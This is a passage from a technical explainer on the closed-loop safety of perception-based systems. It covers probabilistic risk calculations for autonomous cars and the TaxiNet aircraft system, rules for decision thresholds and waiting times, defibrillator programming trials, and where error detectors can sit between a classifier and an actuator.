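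From this starting point, a car that slows by 1 at every step covers 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells, which takes it exactly from cell 1 to cell 56, so it must slow at every step. The classifier must label the pedestrian "pedestrian" or "object" at each of the first nine steps, and "pedestrian" at the tenth, because "object" would leave the car moving at a speed of 1. The probability of stopping is therefore (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 9%, even though the classifier recognises a pedestrian 67% of the time. (The paper prints 0.895, but the product is 0.0895.)

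Slower cars do better because they make more observations before they reach the pavement, and because it takes several wrong labels in a row for them to pick up too much speed.

The method assumes that the scene doesn't change and that the classifier's errors are independent from one step to the next. Independence makes the result worse in this example. If the first label lasted for the whole approach, the car would stop whenever that label was "pedestrian", which is 67% of the time. Correlated errors raise the risk for a loop that needs only one correct label out of many, and lower it for a loop that needs every label to be correct. Which case applies depends on whether the controller can act on a wrong label for one step without failing, so the designer can't tell from the classifier alone.

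### Why the highest recall was not always best

Designers of safety systems often try to maximise recall, but raising recall usually lowers precision. Badithela and colleagues varied the two together and found that no setting was best for all the requirements. With higher recall and lower precision, the car was more likely to stop for a pedestrian but also more likely to stop for an object or an empty pavement.

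The choice then depends on how harmful each error is and how often pedestrians appear. Suppose classifier A recognises 90% of pedestrians but mistakes 30% of other scenes for one, while classifier B recognises 70% and mistakes 4%. The car is moving slowly enough that the last label alone decides whether it stops. If failing to stop for a pedestrian is 100 times as harmful as an unneeded stop, A has the lower expected harm only when a pedestrian is present on more than about 1.3% of approaches. Below that rate, B is better, even though it misses three times as many pedestrians.

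This result also depends on the cost ratio. At 1,000 to 1, A would be better wherever a pedestrian is present on more than about 0.13% of approaches. A fixed limit on missed pedestrians might rule out B on any road.

### TaxiNet: steering an aircraft by camera

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to TaxiNet, a network that Boeing developed for an experimental taxiing system. TaxiNet uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to it. A controller uses both estimates to steer. The system fails if the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

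The researchers replaced the camera and the network with the confusion matrices for 11,108 images. They sorted position into five zones and heading into three. This is the matrix for heading:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 | 2,101 |
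| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) | 1,972 |

The network classifies heading correctly 70% of the time, but it identifies left headings far more reliably than right ones. Its most common mistake is to estimate "left" when the aircraft is heading straight, which makes the controller turn right.

In the chain, the aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. Multiplying the probabilities for position and heading gives a 61% chance that the controller correctly keeps it straight, a 27% chance that it turns it right and a 12% chance that it turns it left. After a right turn, the aircraft is right of the centre line and heading right. If the network then estimates "left" again, the controller turns the aircraft further right, past the 35-degree limit. The chance of this second mistake is 3.7%, so the chance of exceeding the limit within two decisions is 27% of 3.7%, or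 about 1%.

These figures come from a coarse model in which the aircraft jumps between zones, so they are not estimates for a real aircraft. The model also treats position and heading errors as independent, although a bad image probably causes both. The model is more useful for comparing two versions of the system.

### What the run-time guard changed

Păsăreanu and colleagues compared the system with a version that had a run-time guard, which checks each image before the controller uses the network's estimates. They built the guard by recording the activity inside the network for 5,554 other images and finding patterns associated with large errors (more than 1 metre in position or 5 degrees in heading). The guard rejects an image if the network's activity matches one of these patterns. The system then takes another picture, and after ten rejections in a row it aborts or enters a safe state.

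The guard passed 9,125 of the 11,108 images, or 82.1%. The last row of the table comes from multiplying the study's probabilities as before.

| | All images | Images that passed the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Correct heading | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Correct position | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Straight heading estimated as left | 30.4% | 25.0% |
| Right heading estimated as left | 10.7% | 4.8% |
| Chance of exceeding the heading limit within two decisions | 1.0% | 0.4% |

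The guard raised heading accuracy by only six percentage points, but it cut the risk over two decisions by more than half. It removed a large share of the errors in which the network confused right with left, which are the errors that push the aircraft past the limit. Both failures were also less likely with the guard in the study's own calculations over longer periods.

The improvement meant losing some correct predictions. Of the 1,983 images that the guard rejected, the network had the heading right in 840, or 42%. The guard rejected 21% of the images in which the aircraft was heading straight, compared with 5% of those in which the aircraft was heading left. Despite this difference, the chain uses the same pass rate of 82.1% in every state, although the researchers note that separate rates would be more precise.

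Taking another picture helps only if the cause of the rejection has gone. The chain gives every new picture the same 82.1% chance of passing, so the probability of ten rejections in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But if glare or a dirty lens caused the first rejection, the next nine pictures would probably fail too. In the worst case, where every retry fails after a first rejection, the system would abort at 17.9% of its decisions. The very low abort rates in the study therefore depend heavily on the assumption that rejections are independent.

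The analysis also assumes that the images are representative and that conditions stay the same. If the aircraft taxis in rain and the data contain only dry days, the risk estimate may be badly wrong even though every step of the calculation is correct.

### When conditions change

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split TaxiNet's images into bright and dark ones. Heading accuracy was 91% on the bright images and 54% on the dark ones. They built a separate chain for each group and calculated the risk of the aircraft straying too far from the centre line over two stretches of 20 decisions. The aircraft had at least a 90% probability of starting on the centre line, heading straight.

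| Lighting in the two stretches | Worst-case chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled chain treats the lighting as changing at random with every decision. Its estimate is about ten times too high for an aircraft that stays in bright light and far too low for one that stays in the dark. Separate chains also capture much of the correlation between errors, because a lasting cause such as darkness raises the error rate for many decisions in a row.

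The designer may not know in advance how long an episode will last or in what order the conditions will come. Watson and colleagues give a rule for this. If the chance of failure in any one stretch is at most ε, the chance of failure over *k* stretches is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

For example, if the risk of failure is at most 1% per stretch, the risk over 20 stretches is at most about 18%. The rule holds even if errors are not independent across stretches, but an aircraft that has not failed must begin each new stretch in a condition at least as good as the one assumed for the first. An aircraft that ends one stretch near the edge of the taxiway may not meet this requirement, so engineers have to check the requirement for every kind of stretch.

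The same approach works for routes. For a simulated model racing car, the worst-case chance of failure was 6.9% over four right turns and 33.8% over four left turns. A single error rate for the whole track would not have shown this difference.

These calculations require data from each condition. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate how far an old calculation still applies in a new environment. The method gives each probability in the chain a range and calculates the worst-case risk within those ranges. It then uses some data from the new environment to estimate the chance that the true probabilities there fall inside the ranges. The result might be a 90% chance that the loop is safe in at least 95% of episodes. If the first figure is low, the loop may still be safe in the new environment,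 but the old calculation provides little evidence of it. Peper and colleagues tested the method only on an artificial route-following task and a simple simulated car, so its value for a real vehicle is unclear.

### When the error rates are uncertain

Even in familiar conditions, the numbers in a confusion matrix are estimates. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters by comparing calculated risks with simulated crashes. The researchers first drove a car towards a stationary vehicle 500 times at a steady speed and recorded how often its detector found the vehicle at each distance, which gave 181,000 data points. They then ran 500 tests with automatic braking, starting 50 metres away at 20 metres a second, and the car crashed in 330 of them.

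In later work, Badithela and colleagues used a chain with one estimated detection rate for each band of distances. The range of risk calculated this way never included the true risk at any band width. Cleaveland and colleagues replaced each rate with a range that allowed for the limited data and for changes in detection within a band. Their calculated range of risk included the true risk at every band width, but wide bands can make it too broad to help much in deciding whether the system is safe enough.

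For the final result to hold with 95% confidence, the chance that any of the ranges is wrong must be at most 5%. Cleaveland and colleagues divide that 5% equally among the bands, so with 20 bands each band's range may have at most a 0.25% chance of being wrong. This works however the errors are correlated, because the chance that at least one range is wrong can never exceed the sum of the separate chances.

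Engineers can use the same sum for the steps of an episode, but *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) warns that the resulting limits become too cautious for practical use over long periods. If a system makes one decision a second for an hour, a total allowance of 1% leaves less than 3 in a million for each decision. Newer methods avoid this by setting limits on the errors over a whole trajectory, which takes account of how errors at different times are related. These methods need recordings of many complete episodes, and thousands of windows from a few episodes are a poor substitute.

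### Better perception, worse decisions

A more accurate classifier can make particular decisions worse. Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, ran the same object detector on low- and high-resolution versions of driving images. They passed both sets of detections to the same braking controller and scored its commands against the true scene, with penalties for braking too little, braking unnecessarily and changing commands. The difference between the two scores is the value of the extra computation for that decision.

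In one scene, the high-resolution version found a bus that the low-resolution version had missed. The bus was outside the car's path, but the software estimated its position wrongly and braked hard. Better detection therefore led to an unneeded intervention.

The higher resolution changed the score for 2,893 of 34,149 images from 850 scenes, and 47% of those changes were for the worse. Using it for every image reduced the total penalty by only 1.1%, with an uncertainty range from an 18% increase to a 17% reduction. A perfect selector that used it on at most one image in five would have reduced the penalty by 31%. No real system could make that selection, because it requires knowing the true scene and both results in advance.

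To see why decisions got worse, Cong and Luong looked at a smaller set of scenes and supplied the true positions of correctly detected objects. In 76% of the images where the decision got worse, the controller had reacted to a false detection added by the higher resolution. The most common reason for a better decision was that the detector had found an object it missed at the lower resolution.

An upgrade can worsen many decisions and still help overall. On another dataset, KITTI, the higher resolution worsened 34% of the braking decisions it affected but removed 52% of the total penalty. Swapping one detector for another with nearly the same recall also worsened about half of the decisions it affected. Much of the harm therefore seems to come from changing which errors the detector makes, and a designer can expect some of it from any update.

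The result also depends on the controller. In 40 of the 79 images where the higher resolution affected both a braking controller and a route planner, it helped one and harmed the other. Even if an upgrade is safe with one controller, its risk needs to be recalculated for another.

These scores cover one decision at a time, with everything before it held fixed. Cong and Luong also let a simulated car continue for 8 seconds after each choice. The choice changed the safety score over that period in 70 cases, and the single-decision score correctly predicted whether the change was for better or worse in 57% of them. The uncertainty range is 41% to 73%, so the prediction may be no better than chance.

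## Set the decision threshold and the waiting time

A designer can change a loop's errors without changing the classifier, by adjusting the decision threshold and the waiting time. The decision threshold is the confidence required to label a window positive, meaning that an intervention is needed. The waiting time is how long windows must stay positive before the actuator acts. Raising either one prevents some unneeded interventions but makes it more likely that needed ones are suppressed or late.

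The costs of false alarms and missed hazards determine the threshold for a single decision. A loop that waits bases its decision on several windows, so the designer has to choose the threshold and the waiting time together. A low threshold with a long wait can cause as few false alarms as a high threshold with no wait, but the loop with the long wait will respond to faint hazards that last and miss obvious ones that pass quickly.

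### Rules for combining windows

Suppose a classifier classifies one window per second. It raises a false alarm in 1% of windows without a hazard and detects 90% of windows with one. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a loop that acts on every positive window makes about 864 unnecessary interventions a day.

A consecutive-window rule makes the loop wait for a set number of positive windows in a row before it intervenes. If each window has a 1% chance of a false alarm and errors are independent, the chance that three given windows are all false alarms is one in a million. A loop that requires three would then make about one unneeded intervention every 12 days.

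The price is a delay. If the classifier recognises each window of a hazard with probability *p*, the average number of windows before it has recognised three in a row is

1/*p* + 1/*p*² + 1/*p*³

With *p* = 0.9, this comes to 3.7 windows. Some waits are much longer, because a single miss resets the count. After five seconds, the loop has still not responded to about one hazard in eight.

A *k*-of-*n* rule, which triggers the intervention when at least *k* of the last *n* windows are positive, is more tolerant of missed windows. With a three-of-five rule, the loop can miss two windows and still respond within five seconds.

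Counting rules treat all positive windows alike. A sequential test instead keeps a running score of the evidence and triggers the intervention when the score reaches a limit. One such test, the cumulative sum, updates the score after each window:

new score = the larger of 0 and [old score + ln(P(output | hazard) / P(output | no hazard))]

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the fraction is how many times more likely the classifier's output is with a hazard than without one. A positive window is 0.9/0.01 = 90 times more likely with a hazard, so it adds ln 90, or 4.5. A negative window is about a tenth as likely (0.1/0.99), so it subtracts 2.3. The score cannot fall below 0, because a long quiet spell would otherwise push it so low that it would take many windows to rise again when a new hazard appeared.

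With a limit of 11, three positives in a row reach 13.5 and trigger the intervention. Two positives, a miss and another positive reach 11.2, which also triggers it. The table compares the rules, assuming that errors are independent.

| Rule | False alarms a day | Average windows to respond | Response within 3 windows | Response within 5 windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any positive window | 864 | 1.1 | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
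| Three in a row | 0.09 | 3.7 | 73% | 87% |
| Three of the last five | 0.5 | 3.3 | 73% | 99% |
| Cumulative sum, limit 11 | 0.25 | 3.4 | 73% | 97% |

If the deadline is three seconds away, none of the last three rules is good enough, and the designer needs a better classifier or an earlier warning. If it is five seconds away, the "three of the last five" rule looks better than "three in a row", unless one unneeded intervention every two days is too many.

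The cumulative sum can also use a classifier's score instead of a yes or no. The designer can work out the ratio for each score, so that a window classified with high confidence counts for more than one classified with low confidence. To set the limit, the designer can run the test on long recordings without hazards and see how often it triggers.

### Errors that outlast the wait

Waiting removes far fewer false alarms when one false alarm makes the next more likely. In the table below, the classifier still raises a false alarm in 1% of windows, but the chance that one false alarm follows another varies. The last column shows how many unneeded interventions remain under the three-in-a-row rule.

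| Chance that a false alarm follows a false alarm | Separate runs of false alarms a day | Runs lasting at least three windows |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 855 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 778 | 8 |
| 50% | 432 | 108 |
| 90% | 86 | 70 |

At 90%, the rule removes only about a fifth of the runs, and it delays the response to every real hazard. The designer therefore needs to know how long false alarms usually last, because a shorter wait removes few of them.

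When windows overlap, a single burst of noise can satisfy a rule that requires three detections in a row. If a 4.5-second window moves forward one second at a time, each window shares 78% of its data with the one before, so a momentary burst appears in four or five consecutive windows. Three windows that share no data would take 13.5 seconds.

In a newer kind of defibrillator, with its lead outside the heart and blood vessels, the chance that a sensing error leads to a shock seems to depend heavily on the error's cause. *Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillators*, a 2025 review, cites an analysis by Swerdlow and colleagues of 299 patients. Electrical noise from muscles caused 61% of the episodes in which the device counted signals that were not heartbeats, but only 3.2% of the muscle-noise episodes led to a shock. In another 20%, the device counted the signal from the heart's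 upper chambers as an extra beat, and 21.8% of those led to a shock. This error was a third as common as muscle noise but caused about twice as many shocks. Muscle noise probably caused fewer because it stops when the muscle relaxes, while the upper chambers produce their signal at every heartbeat.

Correlated misses mainly delay responses to hazards that the classifier misses at first. If each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the average response under the three-in-a-row rule slows only from 3.7 windows to 4.3. But for the one hazard in ten whose first window is missed, the response takes 13 windows on average. The overall average can therefore look acceptable even though help for these hazards comes far too late.

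### Separate thresholds for starting and stopping

With a single threshold, an intervention can switch on and off repeatedly. Suppose a headset blurs the picture whenever the score for sickness is above 0.6, and the wearer's score drifts between 0.55 and 0.65. The picture will keep blurring and clearing, which may be worse than leaving it blurred or clear. A gap between the thresholds for starting and stopping, which engineers call hysteresis, can prevent this. If the blur starts above 0.7 and stops only below 0.5, the same drift doesn't change the picture.

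Stopping an intervention can also have a waiting time, and a badly chosen one prolongs the intervention after the need has passed. This happened to the woman whose defibrillator shocked her six times, because her device needed five normal beats to close an episode.

A loop may also need less evidence to repeat an intervention than to begin one. Streitner, Herrmann and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of Shocks on Mortality in Patients with Ischemic or Dilated Cardiomyopathy*, describe defibrillators that needed 18 out of 24 intervals to be rapid to detect ventricular fibrillation, but only 9 out of 12 to detect that it had continued after treatment. By then the patient has spent longer in a dangerous rhythm, so a second long wait would do more harm than the first.

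### How a defibrillator classifies a rhythm

Implanted defibrillators provide the best evidence on these settings, because researchers have changed them in randomised trials and counted the deaths. The first test in a defibrillator combines a threshold with a wait: the heart must beat faster than a programmed rate for a programmed time. Fleeman and Aleong (2019), in *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*, explain what follows. The device checks whether the fast rhythm really comes from the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers, or from above them. It can use three properties of the heartbeat:

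- Onset. Ventricular tachycardia usually starts abruptly, while a healthy heart speeds up gradually during exercise.
- Stability. Ventricular tachycardia is usually regular, while atrial fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm of the upper chambers, makes the ventricles beat irregularly.
- Waveform. A beat that starts in the ventricles usually produces a differently shaped signal from a normal beat.

For the waveform check, Medtronic devices store a template of the patient's normal beat. A new beat counts as a match if it is at least 70% similar, and the device withholds treatment if three or more of the last eight beats match (a *k*-of-*n* rule). Doctors can lower the 70% threshold to prevent more unneeded shocks, but the device is then more likely to leave a real ventricular tachycardia untreated.

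Devices with a second lead in the upper chambers can also compare how fast the upper chambers and the ventricles beat. If the ventricles beat faster, the rhythm almost certainly comes from them.

Every check misclassifies some rhythms. Atrial fibrillation can look regular when it is very fast, and an irregular ventricular tachycardia can look like atrial fibrillation. For the fastest rhythms, many devices skip the checks and treat based on rate and duration alone.

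A longer wait helps only with brief episodes. Atrial fibrillation can last for hours, so the device still needs the rate limit and the waveform check. *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies* (Leong, Arnold and Whinnett, 2024) cites a trial in which rhythms from above the ventricles, such as atrial fibrillation, caused 93% of the inappropriate shocks from conventional implanted devices.

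### Two trials of treating less and later

Doctors used to program defibrillators to respond quickly to fairly low heart rates because they feared a patient might die while the device waited. The MADIT-RIT trial tested this practice in 1,500 patients who had a high risk of a dangerous rhythm but had not yet had one. It randomly assigned each patient to one of three programs. *State of the art of ICD programming* (Mastenbroek, Pedersen and colleagues, 2014) lists their settings.

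| Beats a minute | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 to 199 | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Record only | Treat after 60 seconds |
| 200 to 249 | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 12 seconds |
| 250 or more | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 2.5 seconds |

The high-rate program mainly raised the threshold, and the delayed program mainly lengthened the wait. Both reduced inappropriate therapy, which means pacing or a shock for a rhythm that did not come from the ventricles. For the better program, Fleeman and Aleong give hazard ratios of 0.21 for inappropriate therapy and 0.45 for death from any cause, compared with conventional programming. A hazard ratio compares how quickly an event occurs in two groups, so patients with the better program died at less than half the rate of patients with conventional programming.

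The figure for death belongs to the high-rate program. It is good evidence for a higher threshold, but weaker evidence for a longer wait.

ADVANCE III tested the wait more directly. According to MDedge, 94 medical centres randomly assigned 1,902 patients to standard or prolonged detection. The standard setting required 18 of the last 24 heartbeat intervals to be short, and the prolonged setting required 30 of the last 40. At 200 beats a minute, 18 intervals take 5.4 seconds and 30 take 9 seconds, so the prolonged setting added 3.6 seconds.

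Counting beats rather than seconds shortens the wait for faster rhythms, since 30 intervals take 7.2 seconds at 250 beats a minute. A *k*-of-*n* count also suits fibrillation because the device misses some of its small, erratic signals, and each miss would restart a consecutive count.

The trial followed patients for a median of 12 months and recorded these rates:

| Events per 100 patient-years | 18 of 24 | 30 of 40 |
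|---|---|---|
| All treatments | 67 | 42 |
| Pacing | 37 | 23 |
| Shocks | 30 | 19 |
| First inappropriate shock | 11.6 | 5.1 |
| Fainting from an arrhythmia | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Death | 6.3 | 5.5 |

The falls in total treatments, pacing and inappropriate shocks were too large to put down to chance. The fall in all shocks was borderline, and the difference in deaths could easily have been chance. Fainting is the main concern if the wait is too long. It was more common with the longer wait, but so few patients fainted that the true effect could lie anywhere between a 24% reduction and a more than threefold increase. The usual summary, that fainting did not differ significantly, is correct but does not rule out a large increase. Analyses that pool several trials are more reassuring, because according to Leong and colleagues they found no increase in fainting.

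### Why a correct label did not always call for a shock

In both trials, the longer waits reduced both misclassification and the number of "appropriate" treatments, meaning treatments for rhythms that did come from the ventricles. If every such rhythm had needed treatment, the missing treatments would have been suppressed interventions, and more patients would probably have died or fainted.

Many of the rhythms stopped by themselves. Mastenbroek and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which 34% of fast ventricular tachycardias ended while the defibrillator charged for a shock, which took a median of 3.3 seconds. This makes it more plausible that a wait less than four seconds longer could cut treatments by more than a third in ADVANCE III.

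In two older trials that compared patients with and without defibrillators, the devices gave two to three times as many appropriate treatments as there were sudden cardiac arrests in the group without them. The devices must therefore have been treating many rhythms that the patients would have survived.

A shock is therefore "appropriate" if the classifier labelled the rhythm correctly, but whether the patient needs it depends on what the rhythm does next. If the tachycardia is about to stop by itself, the shock is unnecessary, and better recognition of ventricular tachycardia would not have prevented it. The class that calls for a shock is closer to "ventricular tachycardia that will continue", and the simplest way to identify it is to wait and see whether the rhythm persists.

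How long a device should wait remains a matter of judgement. Mastenbroek and colleagues show a recording in which a patient's tachycardia ended by itself after more than 30 beats. Even the longer setting in ADVANCE III could have triggered pacing in that case. In their own study in Utrecht, they programmed devices to wait for 60 of 80 intervals, which takes 18 seconds at 200 beats a minute. They used a sequential test for the study, with a rule to end it early if too many patients came to harm.

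Waiting helps only when hazards often end by themselves and the deadline is far enough away. Cars have much less time to wait. Uber's test car in Tempe travelled about 20 metres during a one-second braking delay.

### Did less treatment prevent deaths?

The lower death rate in MADIT-RIT surprised people because the high-rate program only treated patients less. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) calls the results "hypothesis generating". A later analysis by Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues, *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*, still described the cause as incompletely evaluated.

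One explanation is that the treatments do harm. Pacing, for example, speeds up a small share of tachycardias instead of stopping them. In one group of patients that Fleeman and Aleong discuss, a single inappropriate shock was associated with a 1.6 times higher risk of death, and five with a 3.7 times higher risk.

But a failing heart can cause both the shocks and the death. Comparing two causes of inappropriate shocks helps to separate these explanations. In a study of 1,411 patients, also in Fleeman and Aleong's review, shocks due to atrial fibrillation were associated with higher mortality, while shocks due to a faulty lead were not. The patient feels the same jolt in both cases, but a faulty lead is not a sign of poor heart health. Leong and colleagues report a similar pattern in data from five trials, where appropriate shocks were associated with a higher risk of death, but inappropriate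 shocks and pacing were not.

Streitner and colleagues followed 561 patients and also found no link between inappropriate shocks and death. But only 51 of these patients had an inappropriate shock, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. It also excluded anyone who died within 24 hours of a shock, when direct harm would be easiest to see.

MADIT-RIT assigned its programs at random, so differences in how sick the patients were are unlikely to explain the gap in mortality. Either less treatment prevented some deaths or chance exaggerated the gap. ADVANCE III found no clear difference in mortality. The American College of Cardiology's *Avoid Delivering Therapies for Nonsustained Arrhythmias in ICD Patients* (2014) suggests that the two trials' results may differ because their delays were different lengths. In ADVANCE III, survival improved among patients with single-chamber devices,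 according to the American College of Cardiology's *ADVANCEIII Trial Shows Better Outcomes With Long Detection Programming* (2017), but a result in one subgroup is more likely to be due to chance than a result in the whole trial. Pooled analyses show fewer deaths with longer detection, but they include both trials, so they don't independently confirm the finding.

A designer can rely on the reduction in unneeded treatment. The reduction in deaths is plausible but much less certain, and we don't know which part of the treatment, if any, is harmful. Most of the treatments that the new programs avoided in MADIT-RIT were pacing, but the five-trial data do not link pacing to death.

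### Rhythms that the new settings leave untreated

In an editorial quoted by Stuart in *AHA*, the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff advised doctors to wait for certainty. He wrote that this would cause "systematic underdetection of some important arrhythmias" but improve survival overall.

Some of the patients harmed this way have a ventricular tachycardia too slow to reach the device's rate limit, so the device would treat them only if the rhythm sped up. Leong and colleagues describe case reports in which the slow tachycardia went undiagnosed and appeared as worsening heart failure, breathing failure or acute liver failure. Slow tachycardias make up around 6% of cases, and doctors often fail to recognise them. Each window of such a rhythm may do little damage, but the device can withhold treatment for days.

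A registry of more than 500 patients whose defibrillators treated only rhythms above 220 beats a minute suggests that serious harm is uncommon at this threshold. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* reports that untreated arrhythmias between 170 and 220 that caused symptoms were rare, at 1.9%, and that the investigators attributed no deaths to the programming. All the patients had received their defibrillators as a precaution, so the result may not hold for people who have already survived a dangerous rhythm.

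A defibrillator can also miss fibrillation when the signals are too weak or irregular for it to count. Leong and colleagues report that, in a series of cases where working defibrillators failed to treat fibrillation, the rhythm had not met the programmed criteria in 90% of them. In an autopsy study, failure to treat fibrillation explained 6.4% of deaths among people with defibrillators. Raising the required count can only make this problem worse, because the device may never count enough signals to reach it.

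The settings also depend on the device. In *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*, Martini, Kalscheur and colleagues (2022) had to use different settings for four manufacturers' devices to apply one policy. For the fastest rhythms, the Medtronic devices waited for 30 of 40 intervals above 194 beats a minute, while the Boston Scientific devices waited 7 seconds above 220. At the lowest rate that each device treated as fibrillation, the waits ranged from about 6 to 9 seconds.

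None of the 193 patients with the new settings had inappropriate therapy, compared with 2.4% of 254 earlier patients, and mortality was similar. This was a before-and-after comparison at a single centre, so other changes in care may have contributed, and almost all the patients were men. Martini and colleagues also cite a national study of devices implanted before MADIT-RIT. Within 20 months of the trial, doctors had reprogrammed 64% of these devices but had given only 2% the high-rate or delayed settings.

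### Machine-learning detection

Machine learning in implanted devices has so far been used mostly for tasks other than deciding when to shock. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* (Antoun, Alkhayer and colleagues, 2025) reviews programs that filter false alerts before they reach a clinic or predict dangerous rhythms weeks ahead. In one large study, a neural network in implanted heart monitors cut alerts that needed no action by 58%. Devices that learn to adjust their own settings are still experimental.

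The Jewel, a wearable defibrillator patch that the patient sticks to the skin, uses a machine-learning model to detect dangerous heart rhythms. It received US approval in April 2025, according to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data*. The model labels successive segments of the heart signal, and a set number of dangerous labels in a row starts an alarm, according to Innolitics' *Jewel Patch Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillator (P-WCD)*. The device then does more analysis and waits 8 seconds before it delivers a shock.

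*A Patch Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillator for Patients at Risk of Sudden Cardiac Arrest* (Hummel, Houmsse and colleagues, 2024) tested a wearable patch defibrillator on 305 patients. The device gave 11 shocks, of which 9 were appropriate, and 8 of those restored the heart rhythm at the first attempt. The rate of inappropriate shocks was 0.36 per 100 patient-months (about 4 per 100 patient-years), well below the study's target of 2 per 100 patient-months. Because there were only two such shocks, the true rate could be several times higher or lower. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the device's model did better than ordinary rules about heart rate.

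Nine appropriate shocks are even weaker evidence of how often the model misses a dangerous rhythm. If it detected nine episodes out of nine, its true detection rate could still be as low as 72%, at 95% confidence. The FDA made approval conditional on a further study of the detection rate and suggested collecting at least 200 episodes. If the model detected all 200, its true rate would be above 98%, at the same confidence level.

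## Place a detector between the classifier and the actuator

Adjusting the threshold or the waiting time doesn't help much when the classifier repeats the same wrong label for many windows, because these adjustments only change how the loop uses the labels. The loop then needs other evidence. A detector is a second component that accepts or rejects the classifier's output, or the command based on it. Designers decide separately how the loop responds to a rejection. The detector's position determines which errors it can catch and how much of the time before the deadline it uses.

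### Five positions for a detector

| Position | What it checks | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses | Delay it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | The readings, before classification | Faulty, missing or unfamiliar data | Mistakes on data that look normal | Very little, unless it compares readings over time |
| Confidence or internal signals | The classifier's scores, or the activity inside it | Doubtful labels, even on ordinary data | Confident mistakes that resemble correct labels | Milliseconds, or more if it needs a second large network |
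| Sequence of labels | Several recent labels together | Brief errors and implausible changes | A wrong label that stays the same | At least one more window |
| Command and current state | The proposed action and measurements of the situation | Dangerous commands, whatever caused them | Dangerous commands that look safe because the measurements are wrong | Usually very little |
| Response to the action | What happens once the actuator starts | Errors with an early, visible effect | Immediate harm, and missing actions that nobody notices | None before the action, but a wrong action runs until the detector stops it |

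A detector on the sensor input needs no access to the classifier, so engineers can build and update the two separately. But the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) warns that such a detector can't easily predict which inputs a particular network will get wrong. The detector works well if the designer has clearly defined the conditions of use and the network makes almost no errors under those conditions. The headset's classifier doesn't meet the second requirement, because it misclassifies about one clean window in ten, and those windows may look normal.

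Two networks trained on the same data can fail on different inputs, which is the survey's reason for checking signals inside the network. The simplest check rejects labels with low softmax scores. A limit of 0.6, for example, would reject the "medium" label that scored 0.47. The guard on the TaxiNet aircraft system used activity deeper in the network. Neither check helps if the network behaves the same way when it is wrong as when it is right.

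A check on the sequence of labels might have helped in Tempe. By 4.2 seconds before impact, Uber's software had changed its label for the woman from "vehicle" to "other" and back. The car was then about 80 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop, so a detector that fired at the second change could have left room to stop. Nobody knows how often the same detector would have fired at harmless objects. In San Francisco, the Cruise car labelled the collision only once and started to pull over 0.05 seconds after it stopped, so the detector would have had no sequence to check.

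The survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that the same command can have different physical results in different states, so a check on the command has to include the current state. An insulin dose that suits a glucose level of 250 mg/dL can be dangerous at 60 mg/dL. The check can also catch errors that don't come from the classifier, such as a mistake in the class-to-action map.

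A correct command can still be corrupted or delayed on its way to the actuator. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, 2022) describes monitors for an automatic emergency brake that cover the communication network as well as the sensor data and the system's behaviour. The network monitors check for signal faults and delays, which a check on the classifier's label would miss.

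### Error signals from the user's brain

A detector in the last position, such as the wheel-slip check in the Cruise car, assesses an action by its effects. Brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into commands for devices such as a cursor or robot arm, can use different evidence because their users know what they meant to do.

When people notice an error, their brains produce an error-related potential, a brief change in voltage that electrodes on the scalp can measure. *Error-related potentials during multitasking involving sensorimotor control* reports a first negative peak about 250 milliseconds after the person sees or feels the error, followed by a positive peak. A detector that uses this signal therefore responds at least a quarter of a second after the error becomes noticeable.

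Error-related potentials can be detected fast enough for typing. *Online detection of error-related potentials boosts the performance of mental typewriters* (Schmidt, Blankertz and Treder, 2012) describes adding a detector to a speller that 11 people controlled with brain signals. The detector recognised errors with 89.1% accuracy and vetoed wrong choices, which made spelling 49% faster on average. People who made the most spelling errors gained the most. After a false alarm in this system, the user only has to choose the letter again.

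Continuous movement is harder to monitor because an error can begin at any moment. In *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials*, Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz (2019) had 15 people steer a robot arm towards a target with their right hand. In 30% of trials, they halted the arm without warning. If the detector recognised the brain's response, the person regained control. The detector caught 70% of the errors and had a true negative rate of 86.8%.

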